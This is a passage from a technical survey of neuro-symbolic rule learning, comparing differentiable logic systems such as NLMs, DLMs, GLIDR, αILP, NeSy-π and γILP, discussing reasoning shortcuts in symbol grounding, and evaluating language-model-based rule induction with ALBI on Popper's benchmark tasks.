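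The fixed number of layers limits how many steps of deduction an NLM can make. In the graph tests, it had to determine whether a path of at most four or six steps joins two points, whereas the two recursive rules for "connected" cover paths of any length. The computation also grows steeply with the number of arguments a predicate may have. If predicates may have three, doubling the number of objects multiplies the computation by about eight, and Dong and colleagues suggest staying below about 1,000 objects. Training can also fail, and only two of ten runs learned "maternal great-uncle" when Zimmer and colleagues repeated the tests.

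The main drawback is that people can't read the rules, which exist only as weights in the small networks. Dong and colleagues acknowledge this and leave extracting readable rules to future work. They could recognize selection sort or bubble sort in some trained NLMs, but only by watching which elements the networks swapped.

*Neuro-Logic Lifelong Learning* uses NLM layers as a knowledge base for a sequence of related tasks. Each new task gets its own output layer, trained from scratch, while the shared layers are reused and trained further. In one sequence, the network learns to identify points next to a red point, then pairs of points exactly two steps apart, and finally points with several red points at that distance. Training loss fell faster than with a separate network for each task, though the difference was clear only for graphs and trees and slight for arithmetic.

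Sharing layers helped less consistently in a blocks world with six blocks, where the networks learned from 50,000 recorded moves per task. It made no difference on the first three of five tasks. On the two hardest, the shared network learned much faster, and some separately trained networks never found the best policy.

However, later training damaged the solutions to earlier tasks unless the researchers kept replaying the old examples. Symbolic learners such as Metagol_DF don't have this problem, because their saved definitions don't change as they learn new ones. Users can also read the saved definitions and delete those they don't need, which nobody can do with shared NLM layers.

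### Making the layers readable again

Differentiable Logic Machines (DLMs), which Zimmer and colleagues introduced, keep the structure of an NLM but replace its small neural networks with units that compute "and" or "or". Each unit usually has two places, and each place holds a mixture of all the available predicates. If their values are p₁, p₂ and so on, an "and" unit computes

(w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …) × (v₁p₁ + v₂p₂ + …),

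where the w weights add up to 1 and so do the v weights. With 100 available predicates, the unit needs 200 weights, whereas giving a weight to each pair would take 4,950. Some units can also negate one of their inputs. An "and" unit can choose the constant "true" for one place, which lets it pass a single predicate on to the next layer unchanged.

Such a network can fit the examples without choosing a single predicate for each place, which leaves no clear rule to read. To prevent this, Zimmer and colleagues add random noise to the choice of weights, gradually sharpen the softmax so that one predicate dominates, and randomly disable parts of the network during training. Afterwards they keep only the predicate with the highest weight in each place and discard every unit that the answer doesn't depend on. With all three techniques, 95 per cent of runs on the family and graph tasks gave readable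 rules that passed every test, compared with 58 per cent for an ordinary softmax without noise.

For grandparent, one DLM learned a program equivalent to this:

```
child(A,B) ← son(A,B)
child(A,B) ← daughter(A,B)
link(A,B,C) ← child(C,A), child(B,C)
grandparent(A,B) ← link(A,B,C)
```

Here son(A,B) means that B is A's son, and grandparent(A,B) means that B is A's grandparent. The DLM invented both child and link, which is true when C is the parent through whom A and B are related. The program as first extracted had seven definitions, including two identical ones for child and some that joined a predicate to itself. Zimmer and colleagues then simplified it and chose meaningful names for its predicates.

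DLMs solved all ten family and graph tasks more reliably than NLMs. DLMs learned "maternal great-uncle" in seven of ten runs, compared with two for NLMs. Readable programs were much harder to get when the system had to learn from rewards. When the task was to find a path through a graph, the best readable policy succeeded in 73 per cent of tests on graphs with ten points and 24 per cent on graphs with 50, while an unreadable version of the same network always succeeded.

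In the blocks world, Zimmer and colleagues found no readable policy when the network learned from rewards. They attribute this to the training schedule, which starts with a few objects and adds more in stages. If the network converges on one program early, it can't easily adapt to the next stage, but if it still hasn't converged by the end, the final policy is hard to turn into rules. They did extract a good program by training the network to imitate a policy that already worked, but this took a stack of four DLMs with eight layers each.

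### One set of schemas for every task

Several of the same researchers also developed a system that uses templates but doesn't need new ones for each task. Glanois, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Neuro-Symbolic Hierarchical Rule Induction*, start from three general schemas:

```
H(X)   ← P(X,Y), Q(Y,X)
H(X,Y) ← P(X,Z), Q(Z,Y)
H(X,Y) ← P(X,Y), Q(Y,X)
```

P and Q can also stand for predicates with one argument, which ignore the second variable. Each layer invents one predicate from each schema, and later layers can build on these predicates. Glanois and colleagues proved that, with "true" and equality in the background, the schemas can generate every rule with at most two body atoms, as long as no predicate has more than two arguments. To make learning easier, they also use "or" to join a third atom to each schema, and add a schema that swaps two arguments.

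To fill the places P and Q, the system learns a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each predicate and each place. It measures how similar each predicate's embedding is to the place's embedding, then uses a softmax to turn these similarities into weights. If three predicates have similarities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and the setting that controls the softmax's sharpness is 0.1, their weights are about 98, 2 and 0.03 per cent. After training, the predicate with the highest weight fills the place. Each new predicate needs only its own embedding, so the system doesn't have to store a weight for every combination.

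Glanois and colleagues report results for 15 of the tasks on which Evans and Grefenstette tested ∂ILP. Their system succeeded in all ten runs on 12 of them, including cyclic and grandparent, which ∂ILP never learned when Purgał and colleagues gave it a general template. It did worse on arithmetic, succeeding in 40 per cent of runs on Buzz and on even numbers with "two further on", and in none on Fizz. All ten Buzz runs had succeeded during training, so a user who kept the run with the lowest training loss could easily have picked a wrong program.

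On a grandparent task with 20 people, the system trained in 89 seconds, while an NLM took 24 minutes and a DLM took 56 minutes.

A larger test used Visual Genome, a collection of photographs whose labels include relations such as "watch on wrist". The system had to identify 150 kinds of object from their relations to other objects, with 213 predicates available. Its first guess was right 53 per cent of the time, the same as a neural network that used features of the images themselves. The right answer was among its first five guesses 60 per cent of the time, against 81 per cent for the network. One learned rule was:

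```
wrist(X) ← watch(Y), on(Y,X)
```

This is a sensible clue but a poor definition, because a table with a watch on it would also count as a wrist. Another rule classifies anything on a laptop or a kite as a logo. A reader can see that these rules describe which things tend to appear together in the photographs.

### Giving gradient descent many invented predicates

The version of ∂ILP with 150 templates takes the opposite approach to a small, carefully chosen set of definitions. Purgał and colleagues could afford so many only because they put weights on single atoms. With 150 templates, two background predicates and three variables, there are about 1,370 possible atoms for each place in a rule body. The number of weights then depends heavily on what the weights stand for:

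| One weight for each | Approximate number of weights |
|---|---|
| Combination of two rules, as in ∂ILP | 500 trillion |
| Rule | 560 million |
| Atom in a given place | 820,000 |

Purgał and colleagues tested this version on 17 tasks about numbers, lists, family trees and graphs. It did better on 13 of them than ∂ILP, which used the same general template and only as many predicates as each task required. Its success rate was 92 per cent on even numbers, against 70 per cent for ∂ILP, and 94 per cent on points next to a red point, against 46 per cent. It did much worse on two tasks, with 30 per cent against 100 per cent on "less than or equal to" and 17 per cent against 84 per cent on membership of a list. Each of these two tasks needs only one predicate, so ∂ILP can in effect search by brute force, giving every possible program its own weight.

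Restarting a smaller system many times is a poor substitute for using 50 invented predicates, which suggests that the larger number does more than provide extra random starting points. Purgał and colleagues tested this on multiples of six, the task on which 60 of 100 runs with 50 templates had found a correct program. With five templates, about one run in 800 made correct predictions. They estimate that it would take 750 such runs to match the chance of success of a single run with 50.

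Extra predicates affect symbolic search very differently. By the bound for metarule learners, going from 5 symbols to 52 multiplies the number of possible four-rule programs by more than a trillion. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights together instead of trying these programs one at a time, and more weights give it more directions in which the loss can fall.

Spare predicates also give each part of the solution more chances to appear. If a program needs five predicates, there are 120 ways to assign their roles to five templates, but about 254 million ways to assign them to 50. Any template that happens to start near "two further on" can take that role, and the others can then build on it. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments show only that extra predicates help.

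A system with this many predicates could also memorize the training examples. To check this, Purgał and colleagues trained on numbers up to 10 and tested on numbers up to 20. They found their system rarely memorized, even when it had enough predicates to do so.

### Rules with branches and loops

None of these systems was built for databases with many thousands of objects. Neural-LP and similar methods can handle databases of that size, but they learn only chains such as grandparent(X,Y) ← parent(X,Z), parent(Z,Y), in which each body atom begins with the variable that ended the previous one. *GLIDR* (Johnson, Kerce and Fekri, 2025) also allows rules that branch or loop. Apart from the training settings, the user chooses only the maximum number of variables.

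GLIDR places a slot between every pair of variables and learns which relation belongs in it. The options are every relation in the background, its inverse, and "always true", which leaves the slot empty. With four variables there are six slots, and with 12 family relations each slot has 25 options. GLIDR can therefore represent about 244 million rule bodies with 150 weights.

To evaluate a rule, GLIDR keeps a list of possible objects for each variable and narrows it step by step. For example, to check whether ann is cal's grandparent, it looks for a person Z who links them. At first Z could be anyone. The atom parent(ann,Z) limits Z to ann's children, and parent(Z,cal) limits it to cal's parents. The rule holds if someone is on both lists and fails otherwise. During training the lists contain soft values, and GLIDR combines them by taking the minimum. Once the relations are fixed, this method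 is exact for rules without loops. In a rule with a loop, each variable may have an object that fits its neighbours even though no single set of objects fits the whole rule, so GLIDR can accept a false conclusion.

Johnson and colleagues tested how well GLIDR fills in missing facts. The table shows how often the right answer ranked first, as a percentage. The second column gives the best result among earlier methods that used only rules.

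| Dataset | Best earlier rule learner | GLIDR with soft weights | Rules extracted from GLIDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family (3,007 people) | 91.0 | 93.2 | 68.4 |
| Kinships (104 people) | 49.5 | 73.5 | 61.7 |
| UMLS (135 biomedical concepts) | 66.0 | 87.8 | 71.2 |
| FB15k-237 (14,541 entities) | 25.5 | 18.6 | not reported |

These gains may be overstated. Johnson and colleagues also report the mean reciprocal rank, which averages scores of 1 for a first place, a half for a second, and so on. It can't be lower than the share of first places if both come from the same rankings. But it is lower on Family, Kinships and UMLS, so the two measures must have been calculated differently. By mean reciprocal rank, GLIDR still leads on Kinships (0.72 against 0.64), but is about level on UMLS (0.81 against 0.80) and behind on Family (0.90 against 0.95).

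GLIDR lost little accuracy until about half of the relations in the training data were wrong. Its main practical problem is speed, because it has to check every possible answer to a query separately. Ranking the answers for FB15k-237 took about 40 hours on four powerful graphics processors. Unlike ∂ILP, GLIDR doesn't invent predicates or apply a rule repeatedly. A relation may appear in its own definition, but GLIDR only looks it up among the known facts.

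One extracted rule shows both the value of readable output and the difficulty of getting it:

```
niece(X,Y) ← niece(X,Z), (aunt(Y,X) or uncle(Y,X)), brother(Y,Z)
```

The weights for one slot were divided between aunt and uncle, so Johnson and colleagues kept both. But the last atom requires Y to be someone's brother, so the rule can never apply to an aunt. They noticed this by reading the rule, and suggest that it was a compromise between separate rules for aunts and uncles.

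### How the methods compare

The next table lists what a user must specify for each method and the largest task each method solved. It omits ANDRE because that method's published comparison with products concerns how to compute "and", not task size.

| Method | What the user sets | Most arguments per predicate | Invented predicates | Readable program | Largest task solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
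| Payani and Fekri | Number of rules, variables and invented predicates | 3 in tests | Yes | Yes | Identifying mutagenic molecules, with 7,045 objects |
| Dong and colleagues (NLM) | Number of layers and arguments | Usually 2 or 3 | Yes, hidden in the weights | No | Blocks world with 50 blocks |
| *Neuro-Logic Lifelong Learning* | Number of layers and order of tasks | 2 in tests | Yes, hidden in shared layers | No | Blocks world with 6 blocks |
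| Zimmer and colleagues (DLM) | Number of layers, units and arguments | 3 in the grandparent example | Yes | Yes, but rarely for hard tasks learned from rewards | Blocks world with 50 blocks, readable only by imitation |
| Glanois and colleagues | Number of layers, with fixed schemas | 2 | Yes, one per schema in each layer | Yes | 150 kinds of object, with 213 predicates |
| Purgał and colleagues | Number of templates, all of one general form | 2 | Yes, up to about 150 | Yes, after removing unused predicates | Multiples of six |
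| Johnson and colleagues (GLIDR) | Number of variables | 2 | No | Yes, but less accurate than the soft weights | Family relations among 3,007 people |

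## Learning rules and symbols together from images

All the systems in that table learn from ready-made facts. Even in the Visual Genome test, people had already labelled the objects and relations in the photographs. To learn from raw images, a system also has to link each symbol in its rules, such as the digit 3, to the pixels that show it, which is called symbol grounding.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual neuro-symbolic design, in which a neural network turns the input into probabilities for a set of symbols and a reasoning layer applies rules to them. Labelling every symbol is expensive, so designers often train the network on the final answers alone. In a standard test, the system trains on pairs of handwritten digit images labelled only with their sum.

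Suppose the network gives the first image a probability of 0.6 of being a 3 and 0.4 of being a 5, and the second image 0.9 of being a 2 and 0.1 of being a 4. If the correct sum is 5, only 3 + 2 fits, so the system gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Raising the first image's probability of being a 3 to 0.7 would increase this to 0.63. Gradient descent therefore pushes the network towards reading the first image as a 3, even though nobody has labelled it.

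In this test, people supply the rule for addition and the network learns to recognize the digits. In ∂ILP's main digit experiments, the digit recognizer was fixed and the system learned the rules. Learning both together is harder because training with a wrong rule makes the network misread digits, and misread digits can make the correct rule fit the examples poorly.

### A trained detector that supplies the facts

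αILP avoids this problem by training the perception network first. It then learns rules in four steps:

1. An object detector finds the objects in an image and estimates the colour, shape and position of each.
2. A converter turns these estimates into soft atoms, such as color(obj3,red). For a relation such as "close by", it applies a small function to the distance between two objects, fitted beforehand on example images.
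3. A search starts from a very general rule, adds one atom at a time, and keeps the rules that score best on the positive images.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the weights of the rules that survive, using soft forward chaining much like ∂ILP's.

For example, the search might produce this rule for images that contain something red:

```
positive(I) ← in(O,I), color(O,red)
```

For each object, αILP multiplies the values of the two body atoms, as ∂ILP does. It then combines the results for all objects with a soft "or" instead of taking the maximum.

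αILP was tested on Kandinsky patterns, artificial pictures of coloured circles, squares and triangles that follow a hidden rule. In the pattern "two pairs", each pair of objects shares a shape, but only one pair also shares a colour. αILP classified every test image correctly on four such patterns, whether it was trained on 20,000 images or 2,000. An ordinary image-recognition network did badly on all four. Another network, which received its input from the same kind of detector as αILP, scored above 90 per cent on two pairs but did worse on the other patterns, so good object detection was not enough on its own.

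αILP also did well on CLEVR-Hans, a set of computer-generated scenes with a deliberate trap. In one class, the large cube is always grey in the training images but can have any colour in the test images. αILP was more than 97 per cent accurate throughout. Its developers say that limiting the length of rules prevents this kind of overfitting, because it leaves less room for an unnecessary condition such as "grey". However, they set the limit separately for each class.

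These results also depended on a lot of prior training. The detector for the Kandinsky patterns was trained on 15,000 pictures with every object labelled, and learning each relation, such as "close by", took another 10,000 pictures. αILP also uses a lot of memory, because it stores links between every rule and every possible fact. *Learning Differentiable Logic Programs for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (Shindo and colleagues, 2024) introduces NEUMANN, a successor that uses less memory and can also answer questions about scenes it has not observed.

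### Inventing relations from scenes

αILP can use a relation such as "same shape" only if someone has defined it. Sha, Shindo and colleagues, in *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Invention*, add a system called NeSy-π that invents such relations. It starts with basic predicates for colour, shape, distance and direction. After each round of αILP's search, it scores the candidate rules by multiplying two averages: the rule's value on positive images, and 1 minus its value on negative ones. A rule that averages 0.9 on positives and 0.2 on negatives scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

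NeSy-π then joins several good rules into one new predicate, which is true if any of them applies. Ten rules could form 1,013 such predicates, so it limits how many rules it may join and keeps only the best results. For scenes in which three objects have the same colour and shape, it can build up this program, shown here without some repeated atoms:

```
inv1(A,B) ← color(A,blue), color(B,blue)
inv1(A,B) ← color(A,red), color(B,red)
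inv2(A,B) ← inv1(A,B), shape(A,sphere), shape(B,sphere)
inv2(A,B) ← inv1(A,B), shape(A,cube), shape(B,cube)
target(I) ← in(A,I), in(B,I), in(C,I), inv2(A,B), inv2(B,C)
```

Here inv1 means "same colour" and inv2 means "same colour and shape". The definitions list particular colours, so they would fail on three green spheres.

*Neural-Symbolic Predicate Invention*, an earlier workshop paper by Sha, Shindo and colleagues, compares αILP with and without predicate invention when both are given only the basic predicates. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly.

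| Pattern | αILP alone | With invented predicates |
|---|---|---|
| Red triangle (2D) | 83 | 100 |
| Two pairs (2D) | 64 | 100 |
| Full house (2D) | 83 | 90 |
| Check mark (2D) | 73 | 100 |
| Three the same (3D) | 55 | 100 |
| Two pairs (3D) | 64 | 100 |
| Shape in shape (3D) | 79 | 100 |
| Check mark (3D) | 87 | 100 |

αILP's score of 64 per cent on two pairs contrasts with its perfect score in the original tests. The datasets differ, but the drop suggests that handwritten definitions did much of the work. Sha and colleagues also attribute the perfect scores in the last column partly to the small number of variations in each pattern. Full house has 3,024 positive variations, too many for NeSy-π to cover fully.

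The later paper reports smaller gains on a harder task, recognizing letters made from 5 to 20 objects. NeSy-π first groups objects that lie on a line, so the rules can describe a few lines instead of every pair of objects. Across 26 letters, the product of the two averages rose from 0.86 to 0.91, and the average learning time fell from 126 minutes to 65.

Even measured distances in a learned definition need checking. For pairs of objects that are close together, NeSy-π invented a predicate covering five distance bands, which Sha and colleagues translate as 15 to 40 per cent of the table's width. But they also state that "close" objects in the positive scenes are at most a seventh of the width apart, or about 14 per cent, which is inconsistent with that range. Because the rule recognized every positive scene, the mismatch probably lies in how the bands translate into distances on the table.

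### Letting the rules propose the labels

A system can use the rules to work out what the images probably show, instead of training perception beforehand. This is abduction, reasoning backwards from a conclusion to facts that would explain it. Marconato and colleagues describe how abductive learning uses these facts as temporary training labels.

Suppose the digits in two images add up to 9, but the network reads them as 4 and 6. The system looks for a pair that adds up to 9 and is as close as possible to the network's reading. Changing one digit gives either 4 and 5 or 3 and 6. If the network assigns a higher probability to 4 and 5, the system trains it on those labels and repeats the process.

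The rules can remain ordinary logic, because no gradient has to pass through them. But the system uses only one explanation at a time, so if the images actually show 3 and 6, it has trained the network on two wrong digits. The method in the opening example instead adds up the probabilities of all the pairs that fit. Marconato and colleagues note that abductive learning is more likely to get stuck in a local minimum, though it can be faster because it doesn't have to consider every combination.

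In 2021 Dai and Muggleton extended abduction to tasks where the rules are also unknown. Their system builds on the same approach as Metagol and searches for a program and image labels that together explain the examples. It then trains the network on those labels and searches again. Preferring short programs helps because many combinations of program and labels could explain a small set of examples.

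### Clustering inputs into symbols

*Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks*, which introduces γILP, objects to pretrained recognizers because they have already learned the symbols from labelled images. It calls this label leakage. γILP instead makes its own symbols by clustering, which means grouping similar inputs:

1. A pretrained encoder turns each image into a list of numbers.
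2. A clustering module groups similar lists and replaces each image with the centre of its group. If it works well, all the 3s fall into one cluster.
3. Facts about images become facts about clusters. For example, "this image comes just before that one" becomes a succ atom that links two clusters.
4. A rule network learns which atoms belong in each rule, while gradient descent also adjusts the clusters.

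The researchers tested γILP on versions of ∂ILP's number tasks in which images of digits replaced the numbers. γILP learned complete rules for predecessor, odd, even and less-than, but not for Fizz or Buzz, which need at least four and six variables respectively in its rule format. It had no labels for individual images, but it had considerable help in finding the digits. The facts specified which images came next to each other in the number sequence, and the researchers set the number of clusters to ten to match the digits.

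Clusters can also change how a reader has to interpret a rule. In another test, γILP saw the sequence 0, 5, 1, 5, 2, 5 and so on, and had to describe the images in even positions, which are all 5s. It learned:

```
target(X) ← before8(X,Y), before10(X,Y), target(Y)
```

Each variable in the rule stands for a whole cluster of images. This is why X can come both eight and ten places before Y, which would be impossible for two single images. Some 5s come eight places before another 5, and some come ten places before one.

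On Kandinsky patterns, γILP also has to invent the predicates, because the images come without stated relations. It learns rules with placeholders for the predicates, and a language model then names each placeholder based on images from the clusters. The table compares γILP's accuracy with that of the best of three image-recognition networks. The experiments used 30 images for training and 30 for testing.

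| Pattern | γILP | Best image network |
|---|---|---|
| Two pairs | 75% | 63% |
| At least one red object | 100% | 80% |
| At least one triangle | 100% | 90% |

These are the best results from ten runs. On 30 balanced test images, random guessing would typically score about 64 per cent in the best of ten runs, so the image network's 63 per cent on two pairs is no better than chance. γILP's 75 per cent looks better than guessing, but its final rule accepts any image in which two objects have the same shape and different colours, which describes only one of the two pairs. The researchers noticed the omission by reading the rule.

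Gao, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Rule Induction from Raw Sequence Inputs*, apply a similar method to measurements over time. Their system, NeurRL, cuts each recording into short segments and sorts them into five clusters, or patterns. It also divides the recording into regions. A rule for heart recordings looked like this:

```
positive ← pattern2(X), region1(X), pattern1(Y), region2(Y)
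```

Gao and colleagues highlighted the matching segments and found that pattern2 was a fall and pattern1 a rise. The rule therefore describes a signal that falls between time points 15 and 25 and rises between 30 and 40. It matched 89 per cent of the positive recordings, and 83 per cent of the recordings it matched were positive.

Across 13 datasets, NeurRL's extracted rules averaged 84 per cent accuracy, compared with 89 per cent for the network itself and 86 per cent for the best earlier method. Gao and colleagues also compared joint training with fixed clusters on five datasets. Joint training was faster on all five and more accurate on four. On one of those four, the running time fell from 313 seconds to 42 and the rules' accuracy rose from 89 to 96 per cent. On the fifth dataset, accuracy fell from 81 to 74 per cent.

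A name such as pattern2 means nothing to readers, so it can't mislead them. But in systems that use familiar names such as "red light" or "3", the network may attach those names to the wrong things.

### Correct answers from wrong symbols

Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut. The system predicts the right labels and follows the rules, but its symbols don't mean what their names suggest. They give the example of a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that reports every pedestrian as a red light still makes the car stop at the right times, though its explanation for stopping is false, so the mistake doesn't increase its training loss.

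The mistake becomes dangerous if engineers reuse the network, for example in an ambulance with an added rule that allows it to pass red lights in an emergency. The ambulance may then drive on when there are people in the road. Formal proofs don't prevent this, because a proof that the car always stops when the predicate pedestrian is true doesn't guarantee that the predicate is true when a pedestrian is present.

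The smallest complete example uses exclusive or (XOR). The system sees two images, each showing 0 or 1, and must answer 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they match. It knows this rule and has to learn the digits. Suppose it reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0:

| Digits in the images | Correct answer | Digits the network reads | System's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 1 and 1 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
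| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

All four answers are correct, although every digit is wrong. More images can't fix this, because the table already covers every possible pair.

If the network reads both images together, there are even more shortcuts. It could read (0, 0) as either (0, 0) or (1, 1), and do the same for (1, 1), which gives 2 × 2 = 4 possibilities. The two differing pairs also give four, so 4 × 4 = 16 readings get every answer right, but only one of them identifies the digits correctly. Using the same network for each image separately removes 14 of the 15 wrong readings and leaves only the swap. A network that read every image as 0, for example, would always answer 0 and get the differing pairs wrong.

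In other tasks, more data does help. A system that learns to add from just two examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. A third example with two images of 2 and a sum of 4 would rule this out if the network reads all images of the same digit the same way, because it would have to read both images as 2.

Learning the rules as well as the symbols creates further shortcuts. Suppose the answer is 1 only if both images show 1. A system given this rule would make wrong predictions if it read 0s as 1s and 1s as 0s. But a system that learns its own rule can make the same swap and still predict every answer correctly, by learning that the answer is 1 only if both digits are 0. Both its symbols and its rule are then wrong. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) describes research on such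 cases, known as joint reasoning shortcuts.

Evans and Grefenstette had already seen something similar when they let ∂ILP learn part of the link between images and numbers. The task was to recognize when one digit is the predecessor of another, meaning the number just before it, and the background contained only succ, the "next number" relation. The system learned to map each digit n to 9 − n, which reversed the order of the digits and let it use succ directly to compute the predecessor. For example, it mapped 4 and its predecessor 3 to 5 and 6, and 6 comes just after 5.

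Anyone who read that rule without examining the network would think it computed the successor, and would find no mistake in its logic. Reusing the symbols would cause new errors. For example, 9 − n is odd whenever n is even, so a correct rule for even numbers would give the wrong answer for every digit.

In two other tasks, the network similarly learned only the distinctions that the labels required. When the task was only to determine whether an image showed 0, ∂ILP learned to recognize 0 but confused the other digits with one another. When the task was to determine whether two digits were the same, it sometimes read 1 as 2 and 2 as 1.

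People can therefore understand a rule over learned symbols only if they have a key that shows which inputs each symbol stands for. A person can make this key for the ten digits by looking at a few images for each symbol. But a few clear examples aren't enough for a symbol like "pedestrian", because the network might recognize pedestrians in most images and confuse them with red lights in others.

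### Ways to prevent or detect shortcuts

**Concept labels.** The most direct remedy is to label some of the symbols. In the XOR example with a shared network, one image labelled 0 is enough to rule out the swap. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) uses a small number of labelled examples as prototypes of what each symbol should look like. It reports significant improvements in learning the right symbols on two artificial tasks and on BDD-OIA, a set of dashcam images. The method assumes that images of the same concept form clusters in the network's internal representation, which is easier to achieve for digits than for varied concepts such as pedestrians.

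The γILP paper calls this kind of information "leakage", and labels do make a test of learning from raw images less demanding. But if people are meant to read the learned rule, labels give its symbols their intended meaning. αILP's detector learned from thousands of labelled objects, so it is much less likely to confuse "red" with "triangle" than a network trained only on the final answers.

**Several tasks at once.** Another remedy is to train the same network on tasks that use the same symbols in different ways. Suppose a second task has the fixed rule that the answer is 1 only when both digits are 1. The swap then fails because it turns two 1s into two 0s, which gives the answer 0 instead of 1. Each task alone might allow a wrong reading, but only the correct reading satisfies both.

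Designers can sometimes check this before training by counting the wrong readings that would still give every correct answer. In the combined task, the count is zero if the network reads each image separately. Marconato and colleagues describe a proof that, for systems based on probabilistic logic, a count of zero also rules out mixtures of wrong readings. The proof assumes unlimited data, a network that fits the data perfectly, and images that show their symbols unambiguously. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* points to rsbench, a set of test tasks with formal procedures for checking whether shortcuts are possible.

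Changes to a system's design can reduce shortcuts. In the XOR example, reading each image separately removed 14 of the 15 shortcuts without any extra labels. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* puts the rules and constraints into one matrix and finds that how designers connect the rules to the network is critical to preventing shortcuts. In abductive learning, the measure of how close two readings are can also reduce the risk.

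**Uncertainty estimates.** If the task can't determine what a symbol means, the system can at least report that the meaning is uncertain. One method, BEARS, combines several networks that fit the data in different ways. In the XOR example, one network might read the digits correctly and another might swap them. They would agree on every answer but disagree on every digit, and that disagreement is a sign that the symbols shouldn't be trusted.

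Many systems can't represent this kind of doubt because they treat the symbols as independent. If the images show 0 and 1, the two networks together allow only "0 and 1" or "1 and 0", both of which give the answer 1. A system that gives each image a separate 50 per cent chance of being 0 also has to allow "0 and 0" and "1 and 1", which lowers the probability of the correct answer to 50 per cent. Training therefore pushes the system towards certainty about one of the two readings, even though the labels don't show which one is right.

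## Language models that propose rules and predicates

A network that learns from raw images has to learn both what its symbols stand for and how they combine. A large language model has already learned much of this from the names, definitions and program code in its training text. It can write a candidate rule as text, so it doesn't need a weight for every atom the rule might contain. The rule may look right but be wrong, so recent systems pair the model with a logic engine that runs each candidate on the examples.

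On the connected task, for example, a language model might propose the faulty rule that requires only an arrow out of X and an arrow into Y. However convincing the model's reasoning sounded, the engine would report a negative example that the rule wrongly covers, and the model could use that example in its next attempt.

### ALBI

Benterki, Vain and colleagues (2026), in *ALBI*, replaced the solver that generates Popper's candidate programs with a language model. Their system repeats three steps, for up to 20 iterations:

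1. **Generate.** The prompt contains the background knowledge, all the examples and the predicates that a rule may use. The model returns three candidate programs, one as simple as possible, one more specific and one with a different structure.
2. **Test.** Prolog runs each candidate on every example and counts the positives it misses and the negatives it wrongly covers.
3. **Constrain.** If no candidate is both complete and consistent, ALBI labels the best one as too general, too specific or invalid Prolog. It sends this label back to the model with some of the examples that the program got wrong.

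To choose the best candidate, ALBI gives 100 points to any program that covers no negatives, plus one point for each per cent of the positives it covers. A program that covers any negatives scores at most 0.5. A rule that covers a tenth of the positives and no negatives thus scores higher than one that covers all the positives and a single negative. ALBI can keep the narrow rule, remove the positives it covers and ask the model for rules that cover the rest, much as FOIL does.

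ALBI's constraints are weaker than Popper's. Popper's solver cannot return a program that an earlier failure has ruled out, but ALBI only describes the failure in the prompt, so the model may repeat the mistake.

Benterki and colleagues tested ALBI on 30 tasks from Popper's benchmark suite, including list processing, games and robot planning. Popper and all three versions of ALBI solved every task. The table also shows the results when the researchers replaced all the predicate names with meaningless ones.

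| System | Iterations with original names | Iterations with meaningless names | Mean time in seconds, original names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popper | 6.8 | names make no difference | 82 |
| ALBI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.7 | 2.6 | 334 |
| ALBI with Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 398 |
| ALBI with GPT 5.4 Pro | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1,632 |

Iteration counts exaggerate ALBI's advantage over Popper, because ALBI tests three programs per iteration. On average it tested four or five programs per task, not far below Popper's 6.8. ALBI's advantage is clearest where Popper's search is slow. On the 1d_flip task, Popper took 1,186 seconds, almost half its total time on all 30 tasks, while ALBI needed one or two iterations.

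The two systems also had different resources. Popper received limits on the number of rules, atoms and variables, which ALBI did without. But the language models used parts of Prolog that the task descriptions didn't offer, such as inequality. GPT 5.4 Pro often shortened programs in this way when ALBI asked it to simplify a finished solution. For example, it rewrote the first of these rules, which checks that every number in a list is even, as the second:

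```
f(A) ← head(A,B), even(B), tail(A,C), f(C)
f([A|B]) ← even(A), f(B)
```

The notation [A|B] means a list that starts with A and continues with B, so the rule no longer needs head and tail. Popper can't write rules in this form.

Simplifying a program can also make it wrong. One task was to learn Andersen's analysis, a method for working out which memory locations each variable in a computer program may refer to. The task had no negative examples, so any program that covered the positive ones would pass, even one that accepted everything. GPT 5.4 Pro shortened a correct rule into a wrong one, and the new version still passed the check in Prolog. Popper's solution to the same task relied on coincidences in the data and, according to Benterki and colleagues, would fail on larger programs. Both results count as successes because the success rate measures only whether a program fits the given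 examples.

Benterki and colleagues add that the scores are perfect partly because the tasks come from Popper's own suite. They also warn that ALBI may miss a solution that exists, that results may change when a company updates its model, and that the method assumes the examples are labelled correctly. They consider Popper the practical choice for tasks it can search in reasonable time.

### Testing without meaningful names

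A language model might solve a family-tree task because it knows what "parent" means, or because it has seen the task before. Benterki and colleagues therefore replaced each predicate name with a label such as p1, which leaves the logic of the task unchanged. The success rate stayed at 100 per cent, but the number of iterations rose by a factor of 1.36 to 1.67. The share of tasks that needed more than one iteration rose from 40 to 57 per cent.

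Some programs also became longer. On a scoring task from a game, Gemini's solution grew from 8 atoms to 18. On one Zendo task, ALBI's solution grew from two rules to seven and took 11 iterations instead of 4. Meaningful names therefore help the model find more compact rules and find them faster.

Benterki and colleagues take the unchanged success rate as evidence that the models reason about logical structure. It shows that the models don't need the names, but they might still recognize a well-known task from its structure. A test of another system, *ADVENT*, suggests that this can happen. Given data about poker hands with the labels X1 and X2 in place of suit and rank, a language model immediately recognized poker. When the same data were presented as trains carrying numbered loads, the model took the problem for a classic puzzle about trains, so the misleading names hid the origin of the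 task better than the meaningless ones.

### ADVENT and invented predicates with meaningful names

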